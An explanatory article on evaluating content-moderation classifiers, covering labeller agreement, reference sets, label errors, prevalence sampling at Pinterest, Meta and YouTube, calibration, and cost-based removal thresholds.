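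Precision, recall and similar metrics measure correctness, with expert labels taken as the truth. Comparing correctness with agreement helps to locate a problem. Low agreement suggests that the policy is ambiguous or the training is poor. If agreement is high but correctness is low, the labellers are making the same mistake, probably because they have all misunderstood part of the policy. Tian and colleagues recommend retraining everyone on that part. A platform that measured only agreement would miss this problem, and adding more reviewers with the same training wouldn't fix it.

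Kappa can also show which part of a decision reviewers disagree on. In *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, a short paper from Google, Yang, Smart and Theron (2023) used made-up data in which three reviewers answered nine questions about each of 1,528 products. They calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two reviewers, for each question separately. It was 0.65 for one question and 0.09 for another, so an auditor would check the wording of the second question before blaming the reviewers.

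The right remedy still depends on why people differ from the experts. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives examples from the labelling of AI models' replies. Some annotators had judged the whole conversation instead of just the reply, which clearer instructions would fix. Others marked replies as unsafe because they dodged a user's objectionable remark without challenging it. The reference label for such replies was "safe", but the policy needed fixing because it didn't specify whether dodging was enough.

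### Does the set resemble the platform?

A reference set with perfect labels is of little use if it leaves out whole kinds of content. Pinterest checks its reference set, the Golden Set, for such gaps by sorting images into 256 clusters. One model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and a second assigns each embedding to a cluster. Coverage is the share of clusters with at least one item in the Golden Set.

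Pinterest also measures how far the mix of clusters in the set differs from live traffic, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). If *D* gives each cluster's share of the Golden Set, *T* gives its share of traffic, and *M* is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ *D* log₂(*D*/*M*) + ½ Σ *T* log₂(*T*/*M*)

where each sum runs over all the clusters. The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no cluster in common. With only two clusters, split 99% to 1% in traffic and evenly in the reference set, it would be about 0.28.

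Pinterest deliberately includes more rare content and difficult cases in its Golden Sets than users normally see, and the set for adult content is balanced between violating and harmless items. Precision on this set will therefore be much higher than on live traffic. Recall and false positive rates may also differ, because the set has a higher share of hard cases.

To choose new items, Pinterest trains a model to estimate from an item's embedding how likely it is to be in the Golden Set already. Items with low scores get priority, so the experts label material unlike what they have labelled before. This should raise coverage quickly. But a cluster counts as covered once the set includes a single item from it, and the clusters are based on how images look. One picture may break a rule while a similar one is allowed, for example because it has an educational caption, and the coverage figure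 wouldn't show whether the set includes both.

### Reviewers and language models compared

Tian and colleagues used the adult content set to compare labellers. They report scores only as percentage-point differences from a single non-expert reviewer. The last column shows informedness, which is recall minus the false positive rate, so flagging more content raises it only if recall rises by more than the false positive rate.

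| Labeller | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three non-expert reviewers | +2.5 | +4.0 | −2.8 | +6.8 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | −8.2 | +13.5 | +16.5 | −3.0 |
| GPT-5, prompt to minimise false positives | −1.0 | −10.3 | −0.5 | −9.8 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced prompt | −10.9 | +9.0 | +20.0 | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | −19.8 | +22.5 | +47.7 | −25.3 |
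| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt to minimise false positives | −19.0 | +19.5 | +43.5 | −24.1 |

Of the labellers compared, only the three reviewers together beat a single reviewer on every measure. With the balanced prompt, GPT-5 finds more violations than a single reviewer but also wrongly flags far more harmless items. With the other prompt, it no longer produces those extra false positives, but its recall falls below the single reviewer's. A similar instruction barely helps Gemini, whose false positive rate is still 43.5 percentage points above the single reviewer's.

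Tian and colleagues conclude that the language models are about as good as one non-expert reviewer. That is fair for GPT-5 on accuracy, since it scores 0.9 points higher than the reviewer with the balanced prompt. But the Golden Set is balanced between harmful and harmless items, while nearly everything on the platform is harmless. If the difference in false positive rates were the same on the platform, GPT-5 would wrongly flag 1,650 more of every 10,000 harmless items than the reviewer would.

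Although the absolute scores are missing, the differences put an upper limit on the single reviewer's recall. Another model in the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a recall 22.6 points higher. Recall can't exceed 100%, so the reviewer found at most 77.4% of the violations in the set. Taking the majority decision of three reviewers raised recall by only four points. If each reviewer found 75% of the violations and they made their mistakes independently, a majority would find 84%, a gain of nine points. The reviewers probably tend to miss the same items, either because these are hard or because everyone has learned the same misreading.

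These results cover one policy area and models that are now several generations old, and Pinterest's production systems combine labellers in ways the table doesn't show. Even so, Pinterest now estimates prevalence with a language model instead of the three-reviewer majority, at less than a thirtieth of the cost. It repeatedly tests that model against the Golden Set to catch drift.

### When the policy changes

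If a classifier's score falls after a policy change, either the classifier has got worse or it is still following the old rule. Pinterest's experts relabel the existing Golden Set under the new policy, so every item has an old and a new label. The items whose labels differ show what the new policy changed, before anyone adjusts a classifier or a prompt.

For example, suppose that a classifier agrees with the experts on 900 of 1,000 posts. A new exception to the policy then changes the correct label for 100 posts from violating to harmless. The classifier had been right about 90 of these, and its answers stay the same. It is now wrong about those 90 and right about the other 10, so its overall score drops from 90% to 82%. It is still right about 90% of the 900 posts whose labels didn't change. The whole drop comes from the new rule, and the remedy is to teach the classifier the exception.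 If its score on the unchanged posts had fallen as well, something would be wrong with the classifier or the software around it.

Pinterest scores its labellers only against the new labels. This would detect a decline, as Pinterest argues, but a single overall score mixes the two causes. Once the experts have relabelled the items, splitting them by whether their label changed needs no further labelling.

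*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a policy change can lower a classifier's measured performance. At the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, 20 expert moderators sorted 50,000 posts into four levels of risk for stirring up hostility between men and women. In each of five rounds, a random 10% of the labels went through double-blind review, and the moderators had to redo the work unless agreement was above 95%. A policy revision then added exemptions that changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The average precision of a fine-tuned language model fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its average recall from 76.6% to 65.6%.

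The new rule alone could explain a drop of that size. If the model had been right about 77% of the relabelled posts and kept its old answers, its accuracy on the full set would fall by about 15 points, or slightly less because the new labels would make some of its old mistakes correct. Lu and colleagues' own system lost less than two points. It compares each post with stored precedents, so they could update it by changing the precedents' labels.

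Relabelling takes a lot of expert time, and Palla and colleagues call it "often impractical" to relabel old training data whenever guidelines change. A small reference set makes relabelling feasible, at least for testing.

### Mistakes in the right answers

Experts also make mistakes, which limit the score that even a perfect classifier can get. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) estimated that limit at Google. The study's language model, PaLM 2, is long out of date, but the problem with labels remains. The researchers had 50,000 English comments with verdicts from Google's trained reviewers, 10,000 for each of four policies and 10,000 that broke none. Two researchers relabelled a random 500 of these, and a third helped to settle disagreements.

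They disagreed with at most 2% of the violation labels under any policy. Of the comments labelled harmless, they thought 8% were violations and couldn't judge another 15% without more context. For example, "Shoot that dirtbag horse!" might be a threat or a remark about a video game.

Suppose a test set has 100 comments labelled as violations and 100 labelled harmless, but 8 of those labelled harmless actually break a policy. A perfect classifier flags those 8 and the test counts them as false positives, so the classifier's measured precision can't be much above 92%. If 2 of the 100 comments labelled as violations are harmless, a perfect classifier doesn't flag them, and its measured recall is 98%. A team that saw 92% precision might spend months looking for faults that the classifier doesn't have.

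The limits are uncertain because the researchers weren't trained in the policies and, unlike the reviewers, couldn't see the surrounding page. The limits also apply only to a balanced set. When violations are rare, even much lower rates of labelling error distort the results more. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 posts break a policy, and the labeller finds them all but also wrongly marks one in every 1,000 harmless posts, adding 999 false violations. A perfect classifier would flag only the 1,000 real violations, so its measured recall would be about 50%.

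Thomas and colleagues also looked at 400 comments on which the model and the reviewers disagreed. For hate speech, the researchers sided with the model in 49% of cases and with the reviewer in 43%. For the other three policies, they sided with the reviewer more often than with the model, by 4 to 16 percentage points. So a large share of the model's apparent errors may have been reviewer errors. Pinterest doesn't publish a comparable estimate of labeling errors in its Golden Set. It could produce one by having other experts relabel a random sample of the set without seeing the original labels.

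In a small live trial, the model highlighted key words in each item for Google's reviewers. Their recall rose by 9 points and their precision by 11 compared with the two weeks before. The reviewers were volunteers and there was no separate control group, so the gains may have had other causes. Highlighting may be good for everyday review, but it is risky for reference labels. Thomas and colleagues warn that it may bias reviewers towards agreeing with the model, and labels made that way would inflate the same model's score in a later test.

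### What practitioners say about labelling

For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who worked on Tamil or other Indian languages, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. Four had worked on trust and safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok, and two built moderation tools or data for various clients. Most of the others were academics or worked at local start-ups.

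One industry interviewee said that their company had given Kenyan moderators posts in Swahili dialects they didn't understand. Companies try to send posts to people who speak the right language, but language-identification software is poor at recognizing these dialects. Another interviewee recalled that a social media company had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring, but added that much had changed since. These individual recollections can't show how common such gaps are, but they suggest a weakness in agreement scores, since two moderators who don't know a dialect may well agree with each other.

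Labellers who know the language also disagree with each other. An interviewee described a word that means "I could not recognize you" in one region and "to neglect someone" in others, so annotators from different regions label the same post differently. A researcher on Tamil said that gig workers, who are usually men, would rate "you are my sweetheart" as harmless. The researcher's own annotators included women who had been harassed, and they recognised such comments as part of a wider pattern. A majority vote would settle either dispute in favour of whichever group supplied more labellers. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, warns that treating disputed cases like clear ones can hide a model's weaknesses. Evaluators could mark the items in a reference set on which experts disagreed and report scores for them separately.

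In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Google researchers Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) describe six-hour workshops with a larger group, 43 experts from companies, universities and civil society in Asia, Europe and North America. They asked the experts how generative AI affects their work, so the study is little help in judging how well platforms label.

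### Is the policy itself right?

A classifier can apply its policy perfectly and still remove posts that should stay up, because the policy is bad. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the people who measure a platform's precision share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they measure, so their results won't reveal a bad rulebook. If the classifier, auditors and appeals staff all apply the same misreading of a rule, measured precision goes up and successful appeals go down. More varied evaluators and fresh test items reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

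Kappa can expose a vague rule, but a clear but unjust rule will still get excellent scores for both agreement and correctness. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that whether a policy is wise is "immaterial" to training their model, which only has to apply the text it is given. Relying heavily on such scores could even make policies worse. Palla and colleagues fear that platforms will come to prefer simple rules that language models apply consistently over rules that allow for context and local custom.

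This is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of good moderation. Testing against the policy is still useful, because it helps distinguish a bad rule from a badly applied one. One of Shahid and colleagues' interviewees, a Kenyan researcher, had studied tweets that used an "us versus them" story to spread ethnic hatred. Twitter left them up, and the researcher concluded that the company must define hate speech differently. That may be right, but Twitter's classifiers may instead have missed tweets that its policy banned. Policy experts could have checked by labelling a sample of the tweets under Twitter's policy. If they labelled the tweets "harmless", the researcher's disagreement would be with the policy, and a better classifier wouldn't resolve it.

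## Sampling live traffic to find what the classifier misses

Expert labels show whether a classifier was right about a post, but a platform still has to choose which posts to label. Flagged posts are easy to find, and labelling a few hundred of them gives a fair estimate of precision. Recall is much harder to measure, because the missed violations are among all the posts the classifier didn't flag.

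The classifier in the earlier example flagged 10,890 of 1,000,000 posts and missed 100 violations. A random sample of 10,000 of the 989,110 unflagged posts would contain about one of those violations on average. More than a third of such samples would contain none, which would suggest a recall of 100%. A sample with one missed violation gives an estimate of 90%, which is correct, and a sample with three gives 75%. Finding about 100 missed violations on a larger platform with the same rates would require labeling roughly a million unflagged posts.

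Companies often publish a proactive rate, which is the share of removed content that the platform found before any user reported it. This rate is easy to mistake for recall. If a classifier finds 90 of 1,000 violating posts and users report three more, the platform removes 93 posts and has a proactive rate of 97%, although the classifier missed 91% of the violations. When Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech was over 97%, Facebook (2021) conceded that the rate doesn't show what the company is missing, and called prevalence its most important metric instead.

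### How Pinterest samples views

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy:

prevalence among views = Σ *vy* / Σ *v*

Here *v* is the number of views an item got that day, and *y* is 1 if it violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Pinterest can't label tens of millions of items a day, so it draws a sample. Sampling in proportion to views alone would turn up few violations, so it also uses risk scores from its enforcement classifiers. In production, each item's sampling weight is

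*w* = *v* × (*s* + ε)

where *s* is the risk score and ε is a tiny positive number that gives every item some chance of selection. An item with twice the views, or twice the score, is about twice as likely to enter the sample. New items that don't have a score yet get a stand-in, such as the day's median.

The resulting sample contains far too much risky content, so its raw share of violations is too high. Pinterest corrects this with the Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator, a formula from 1943 that divides each draw's views by *q*, the item's chance of selection on that draw (its weight divided by the sum of all weights):

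estimated prevalence = Σ (*vy* / *q*) / Σ (*v* / *q*)

The sums now include only the sampled items. Because *q* is roughly proportional to views times risk score, the views cancel, and each draw is weighted in inverse proportion to its risk score.

For a toy calculation, imagine a platform with only two kinds of content and a sample of 10,000 draws that happens to match the expected numbers exactly:

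| | Risky content | Ordinary content |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all views | 5% | 95% |
| Risk score | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Share of these views that violate | 2% | 0.02% |
| Draws in the sample | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Violations found | 100 | 1 |
| Weight of each draw (1 / score) | 5.26 | 100 |

The true prevalence is 5% × 2% + 95% × 0.02% = 0.119%. In the raw sample, 101 of 10,000 draws are violations, or 1.01%. The estimator gives

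(100 × 5.26 + 1 × 100) / (5,000 × 5.26 + 5,000 × 100) = 626 / 526,300 = 0.119%

Pinterest shows a 95% confidence interval with each estimate on its internal dashboards. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The standard error is approximately √(Σ *d*²) / Σ (*v*/*q*), where *d* = (*v*/*q*) × (*y* − estimated prevalence) for each draw. In the toy example, the interval runs from 0.08% to 0.16%. A sample of the same size drawn by views alone would contain about 12 violations and give an interval from 0.05% to 0.19%. Sampling by views alone would take about 26,000 labels to match the narrower interval.

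The drawback is that a few draws can dominate the result. The one violation among the ordinary content supplies 16% of the estimate, while each of the others supplies less than 1%. Pinterest monitors this with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ *a*)² / Σ *a*², where *a* = *v*/*q*

The effective sample size equals the number of draws when all draws have equal weight, and falls as the weights become more uneven. In the toy example it is about 5,500, even though the estimate is more precise than one from 10,000 equally weighted draws. It doesn't reflect how many violations the sample contains, so Pinterest tracks that number too.

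Dobi and colleagues show the same trade-off in a simulation. Using the risk score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower than sampling by views alone, although the effective sample size was only 43% of the number of draws. When they raised the score to the fourth power, to favour risky items far more strongly, a fifth of the draws were violations but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. They recommend favouring risky items only as much as needed to find enough violations.

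In three policy areas, over a year of daily production runs, the share of sampled items that violated the policy was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high as with sampling by views alone. These ratios overstate the reduction in labels needed. In the toy example, the share is 8.5 times as high, but the gain in precision is only what about 2.6 times as many labels would provide. Pinterest keeps absolute prevalence confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the reduction for its real policies.

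### Why the risk score can't be the label

Pinterest gives a language model each sampled item along with the policy, and the model labels the item as violating or not. The classifier's score affects only the item's chance of being sampled. A violation with a low score can still be sampled, in which case it is given a large weight.

If Pinterest used the classifier's own flags as labels, every violation the classifier missed would count as harmless, and measured recall would always be 100%. In the earlier example, measured prevalence would equal the flag rate of 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate. The platform could halve its apparent prevalence just by raising a threshold. With separate labels, a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

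This protection is weaker if the labeller and the classifier make the same mistakes, for example if neither recognises a new slang term for a drug. Pinterest keeps the labelling model separate from its enforcement models and takes no action against the items that model labels. Separate models can still make the same mistakes, so people check a random part of each day's sample.

Pinterest can also use the same daily sample to estimate prevalence in search, in the home feed or in a particular country. It records how many of each sampled item's views came from each of these, so nothing has to be labelled again. The estimates for small countries are less certain because few of the sampled violations had viewers there.

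### Correcting for labelling mistakes

Reweighting the sample doesn't correct wrong labels. Let *p* be the true prevalence, *r* the labeller's recall and *f* the labeller's false positive rate. The labeller marks a share *r* of the violations and a share *f* of everything else, so

measured prevalence = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

If true prevalence is 0.1% and the labeller has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, measured prevalence is 0.09% + 0.0999%, or about 0.19%. Wrongly flagging just 1 in 1,000 harmless items nearly doubles the measured prevalence. Missed violations matter far less. If recall fell from 90% to 80%, measured prevalence would drop by only 0.01 percentage points, whereas doubling the false positive rate would add 0.1 points.

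False positives also make progress look smaller than it is. If the true prevalence halved to 0.05%, the measured figure would fall by only 24%, from 0.19% to 0.145%.

Solving the equation for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease:

*p* = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example, (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%, which is the true prevalence.

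It is hard to estimate *f* precisely enough for this correction. If the platform had estimated it at 0.08% instead of 0.1%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.12%. An estimate of 0.2% would make the corrected prevalence negative. To show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 0.01%, a labeller would have to label about 30,000 randomly chosen harmless items without a mistake. Pinterest therefore normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the difference between the model's labels and people's labels is large enough to look like a real trend.

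Taking *f* from a reference set would be a mistake, because such a set includes more hard cases than live traffic does. In one comparison by Dobi and colleagues on a reference set, GPT-5.4's false positive rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.7%. If reviewers had the same rate on live traffic, they would measure a prevalence of at least 2.7% for a rule that nobody broke. Pinterest instead estimates error rates from the items people check in the daily sample, weighting those items as it does for the prevalence estimate. The weighting also makes mistakes on widely viewed items count for more.

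Pinterest's experts usually find that the labeller's false positives are borderline rather than innocent posts, so the company argues that a figure inflated by them still reflects a worse experience for users. That may be good enough for an internal warning signal, but a public figure for rule-breaking shouldn't include content that the rules allow.

### From prevalence to recall

A platform can also estimate recall from a sample like Pinterest's if it records the classifier's decision on each sampled item. In the toy example, suppose the classifier sends all the risky content to human review and none of the ordinary content. It has then flagged 100 of the 101 violations in the sample, an apparent recall of 99%. After reweighting, recall is 526 / 626, or 84%.

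Even that figure is very uncertain, because it depends on a single missed violation. The estimate would have been 100% with no missed violations in the sample and 64% with three. Despite 10,000 labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50% to over 99%. A platform can know the prevalence of violations fairly well and still know little about its classifier's recall.

Sampling views also misses posts that the classifier deletes before anyone sees them. Prevalence among views therefore reflects only the violations that people saw, and it can fall because the classifier improved or because people posted fewer violations. To calculate the share of violating posts that the classifier catches, a platform has to count posts, including the ones it removed.

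The Facebook method that Torabi and colleagues describe counts posts. It estimates prevalence among the posts left after the system has dealt with the highest-scoring ones. In the example of a million posts, this prevalence is 100 / 989,110, or about 0.01%. Multiplying the prevalence by the number of unflagged posts gives the number of misses used in the recall formula.

The method sorts posts by classifier score into five to ten buckets of equal width. It uses recent human labels to estimate the share of posts in each bucket that are violations, multiplies that by the bucket's share of all posts, and adds up the results. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, because the labels show how often posts in each bucket are violations. But the method assumes that all posts in a bucket are equally likely to be violations, which is a strong assumption for the lowest bucket, where most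 posts are.

When violations are rare, a bucket may contain no labelled violations. Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate uncertainty, repeatedly resamples the labelled posts, so if none is a violation, it gives a prevalence of zero with no uncertainty. Torabi and colleagues avoid this by adding a small imaginary count to each bucket. With five buckets, they add 0.2 violating and 0.2 harmless posts to each. A bucket with 1,000 labelled posts and no violations then has an estimated rate of 0.2 / 1,000.4, or about 0.02%.

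That caution is sensible, but for a policy that one post in 100,000 violates, 0.02% is twenty times the true rate. More labels reduce the effect of the imaginary posts. Facebook could collect about 30,000 labels per policy group over 30 days, and with that many in one bucket the estimate would be 0.0007%. Its experts thought that combining labels over a longer period would hide sudden rises. A second version of the method uses 100 buckets and estimates each one partly from its neighbours, so it can still produce an estimate for a bucket without labels.

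For rare violations, Facebook gave regulators an upper limit on prevalence, with a 97.5% chance that the true prevalence was no higher. An upper limit on the remaining prevalence also gives a lower limit on recall. If the upper limit were 0.03% in the example, the classifier would have missed at most 297 posts, and its recall would be at least 75%, assuming the number of violations it caught is known exactly.

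### Meta's published prevalence

Meta's published prevalence figures count views. According to the company's method page, *Prevalence*, a view happens when a post appears on a user's screen or when someone enlarges a photo or video. Labellers review the whole post, even if the user saw only part of it. For some policies, Meta takes more samples from places where violations are more common, such as Groups, to make the estimate more precise.

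The published range, such as 0.07–0.08%, is a 95% confidence interval. For very rare violations, Meta gives only an upper limit. For example, if a simple random sample of 7,500 views contained no violations, the upper limit would be 0.04%, whether the true prevalence was 0.02% or 0.0002%. The limit may therefore change because the sample is different, even if prevalence on the platform is the same.

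The prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to the 0.07–0.08% mentioned earlier. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But in March 2026 Meta had announced that its next reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence. The drop may be real, but if the models that enforce the policy and the models that measure prevalence miss the same posts, measured prevalence would fall by more than true prevalence. Meta could settle this by having people label the same samples.

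Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook and from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% on Instagram. Meta attributes this to real-world events. The classifiers didn't necessarily get worse, since a classifier with constant recall misses more violations when people post more of them.

Meta partly attributes the Instagram rise described earlier to better reviewer training. Such training had already raised the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook in 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). To limit mistakes, Meta may assign two people to label a sampled item and a third to settle any disagreement.

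The published figures also limit how high the labellers' false positive rate could be. If labellers wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless views as nudity, Meta would be very unlikely to have measured a prevalence of only 0.07–0.08%. But a false positive rate of 0.03% would be compatible with that result, and would mean that about 40% of the measured violations were mistakes.

### YouTube's Violative View Rate

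YouTube's equivalent, the Violative View Rate (VVR), is a single figure that covers nearly all its policies. It is the estimated share of views that went to videos YouTube should have removed. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the VVR fell from 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024.

*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) gives the most detail on the sampling. YouTube divided videos into four bands by risk score, plus a fifth for videos without a score, and sampled about 4,000 views a day. Trained reviewers labelled the videos. Each day YouTube adjusted how many views it took from each band, based on the violation rates of the previous 90 days.

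Barnett, a statistician at MIT, tested the design on an invented population with a VVR of 0.2%. The lowest-risk band had 80% of the views but received only 52.5% of the sample, while the highest-risk band had 1% of the views and received 6.4%. The standard error for one day was 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. Combining 91 such days gives a margin of error of about 0.011 points, close to the 0.010 that YouTube reported at the time. The sampling can therefore plausibly deliver the precision that YouTube claims. (Barnett's conclusion puts the VVR itself at about 0.01%, but that is a slip. His table says 0.18%.)

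Google commissioned and paid for this review. Barnett saw internal descriptions of the method but not the underlying data, and didn't evaluate the quality of decisions by YouTube's reviewers. That gap is important because the confidence intervals don't account for reviewer quality, according to YouTube's help page. At a VVR of 0.08–0.09%, a reviewer false positive rate of 0.02% would add about 0.02 percentage points to the estimate, twice the width of the published interval.

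The long decline also reflects more than better classifiers. The VVR halved in one quarter of 2021, from 0.19–0.21% to 0.09–0.11%, and part of that drop may come from measurement, since Google notes that YouTube keeps changing its methodology. Policy changes affect the VVR too. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* warns that the rate may rise temporarily after a policy update, while the company's systems learn to catch the newly banned content. YouTube's log of changes to its reports shows such a rise after it tightened its online gambling rules in early 2025.

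These numbers can't be used to compare how common violations are on YouTube and Facebook. Facebook's 0.07–0.08% covers only nudity and sexual activity, while the VVR combines most of YouTube's policies. The two companies also have different rules and count views differently. Facebook counts a view when someone scrolls past a post, while YouTube's calculation counts one when someone watches at least part of a video.

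### What a low prevalence can hide

Even a low prevalence can affect users very differently depending on how the violations are spread among them. Suppose everyone on a platform sees 200 posts a day, and 0.05% of all views are of violating posts. If the violations are spread evenly, about half of all users will see at least one in a week. If they all go to 1% of users, those people will see about 70 each in a week, and everyone else will see none.

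Dobi and colleagues propose a complementary measure, user reach, the share of daily users who saw at least one violation. It would distinguish these two cases, though it would still count someone who saw one violation the same as someone who saw 70. Calculating it requires data on individual users, which could be collected by sampling users and then sampling some of each user's views. Pinterest has left this for future work.

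Harmful experiences appear far more common in user surveys than in prevalence figures. Meta (2022) reported that bullying and harassment made up 0.04–0.05% of views on Instagram in the third quarter of 2022. According to The Record, 13% of Instagram users under 16 said in an internal Meta survey that they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. The Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles* reports that 26% of under-16s said they had had a bad experience in the past week from witnessing hostility towards someone over race, religion or identity.

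These figures became widely known through Arturo Bejar, who led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015, according to his *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Bejar, 2023). He later worked for Meta as a consultant, and accuses the company of defining harm too narrowly and "grading its own homework".

The survey shows that a low prevalence is weak evidence that few users have bad experiences. It doesn't show that Meta's prevalence figures are wrong, because it counts people over a week instead of single views. As calculated above, a tiny share of views can reach a large share of users. The answers are also self-reported, and users may object to things that no policy bans.

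These metrics miss some of those experiences entirely. Meta's prevalence metric excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, where unwanted sexual advances may well occur. It also covers only the parts of Facebook and Instagram that together account for more than 90% of views, so it could omit a small feature with many violations. YouTube's VVR excludes spam, and it excludes livestreams unless they later become ordinary videos, so a viewer could see a violent attack live without affecting the rate.

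Meta's metric also doesn't account for severity. Meta says it assumes that harm is proportional to the number of views. A credible death threat read only by its target therefore counts as one view, the same as a glimpse of a nude photograph, and will almost never appear in a random sample. Platforms need other ways to find these cases, such as user reports and targeted investigations, even though these can't produce an unbiased rate. Meta makes an exception for fake accounts on Facebook. It estimates the share of active accounts that are fake, because it assumes they do harm even if nobody sees them.

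Finally, prevalence covers only content that the policy bans. More than a fifth of the under-16s in Meta's survey felt worse about themselves after seeing other people's posts, and most of those posts probably broke no rule. A product's design can also do harm without any violating content. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compared the risk assessments that Snap and YouTube published under the DSA with documents from American lawsuits. The public assessments dealt mainly with content and users' behaviour, while the court documents showed that the companies had also studied risks from features such as autoplay, notifications and recommendations. The court record is incomplete and comes partly from the plaintiffs' filings, so it can't show how common these harms are. The VVR can't show this either, because a teenager kept awake by autoplay may watch only permitted videos.

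## Choosing thresholds and attaching actions to scores

A classifier only produces scores, and the platform decides what to do with a post that scores 0.8. If the platform raises its removal threshold, it can take down fewer harmless posts with the same classifier, but it will also miss more violations.

### What a score should mean

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often posts really break the policy, so that about 80% of the posts it scores at 0.8 are violations. To check this, a platform groups labelled posts by score and compares each group's average score with its share of violations. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

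ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |share of violations − average score|

Here *n* is the number of posts in a group and *N* is the total. An ECE of 0 means the scores match the frequencies in every group.

A classifier can rank posts well and still be badly calibrated. Halving all of a calibrated classifier's scores would keep the posts in the same order, but 80% of the posts now scored at 0.4 would be violations. Torabi and colleagues consider uncalibrated scores good enough for removing the most obvious violations. A platform can't read such a score as a probability, but it can label a sample of the posts above a threshold and check whether the precision is acceptable.

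In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a cheap commercial decision model on 142,658 online comments, each labelled with the share of human raters who called it toxic. When the model gave a 97% probability of toxicity, an average of only 49% of raters had agreed. Yadav then applied isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the frequency seen in labelled data while keeping the scores in order. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.33 to 0.13 on a random sample of comments. Part of the gap between the model's probabilities and the raters' judgments may come from treating the share of raters as a probability, since a comment that splits raters evenly is controversial rather than 50% likely to break a rule.

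### Attaching actions to score bands

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual scheme as having two thresholds. The system removes posts that score above the higher one, keeps posts that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to human reviewers. A platform can add more bands. It might leave posts below 0.2 alone, reduce the reach of those between 0.2 and 0.5, send those between 0.5 and 0.95 to review, and remove the rest.

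Suspensions usually depend on a user's record as well as a single score. On the gaming platform Roblox, a classifier checks voice chat for abuse, and penalties for repeat offenders range from a brief warning to losing access to voice chat (Roblox, 2025).

The right scheme also depends on where the posts come from. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) distinguishes posts that users have reported from all newly uploaded posts. Reported posts are often harmful, so the model removes the clearest violations and people review the rest. New uploads are too numerous for that, so the model picks out posts that look harmless enough to skip review. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta has started to use language models in this second way, taking posts out of the review queue when the models classify them as harmless with high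 confidence.

A platform can also treat a high score as a vote. Stack Exchange deletes a post after six spam flags, and Yan describes an automated system that casts three of them, so three users still have to flag the post.

### The cost rule

Suppose a post has a probability *p* of breaking the policy. Let *F* be the cost of removing a harmless post and *M* the cost of missing a violation. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of *pM*, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Removal is cheaper when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

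*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a wrongful removal does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 9, the platform should remove any post whose probability of violating policy is above 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. If the two harms are swapped, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Only the ratio of the harms matters. Wrongly suspending a user hurts them more than wrongly removing one post, so suspension needs a higher threshold. A miss that could be catastrophic justifies a lower threshold, which is why Anthropic blocks some biology requests that are very likely harmless.

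Nobody can measure objectively how bad a wrongful removal is compared with a miss, and Yadav calls the right threshold "a contested value judgment". But if the scores are calibrated, a threshold of *t* implies that a wrongful removal is *t* / (1 − *t*) times as bad as a miss, so a platform that removes posts only above 0.95 treats a wrongful removal as 19 times as bad. The scores from Yadav's model aren't calibrated, so a platform that used it with a threshold of 0.9 would remove comments that only half of the raters found toxic, in effect treating the two mistakes as about equally bad.

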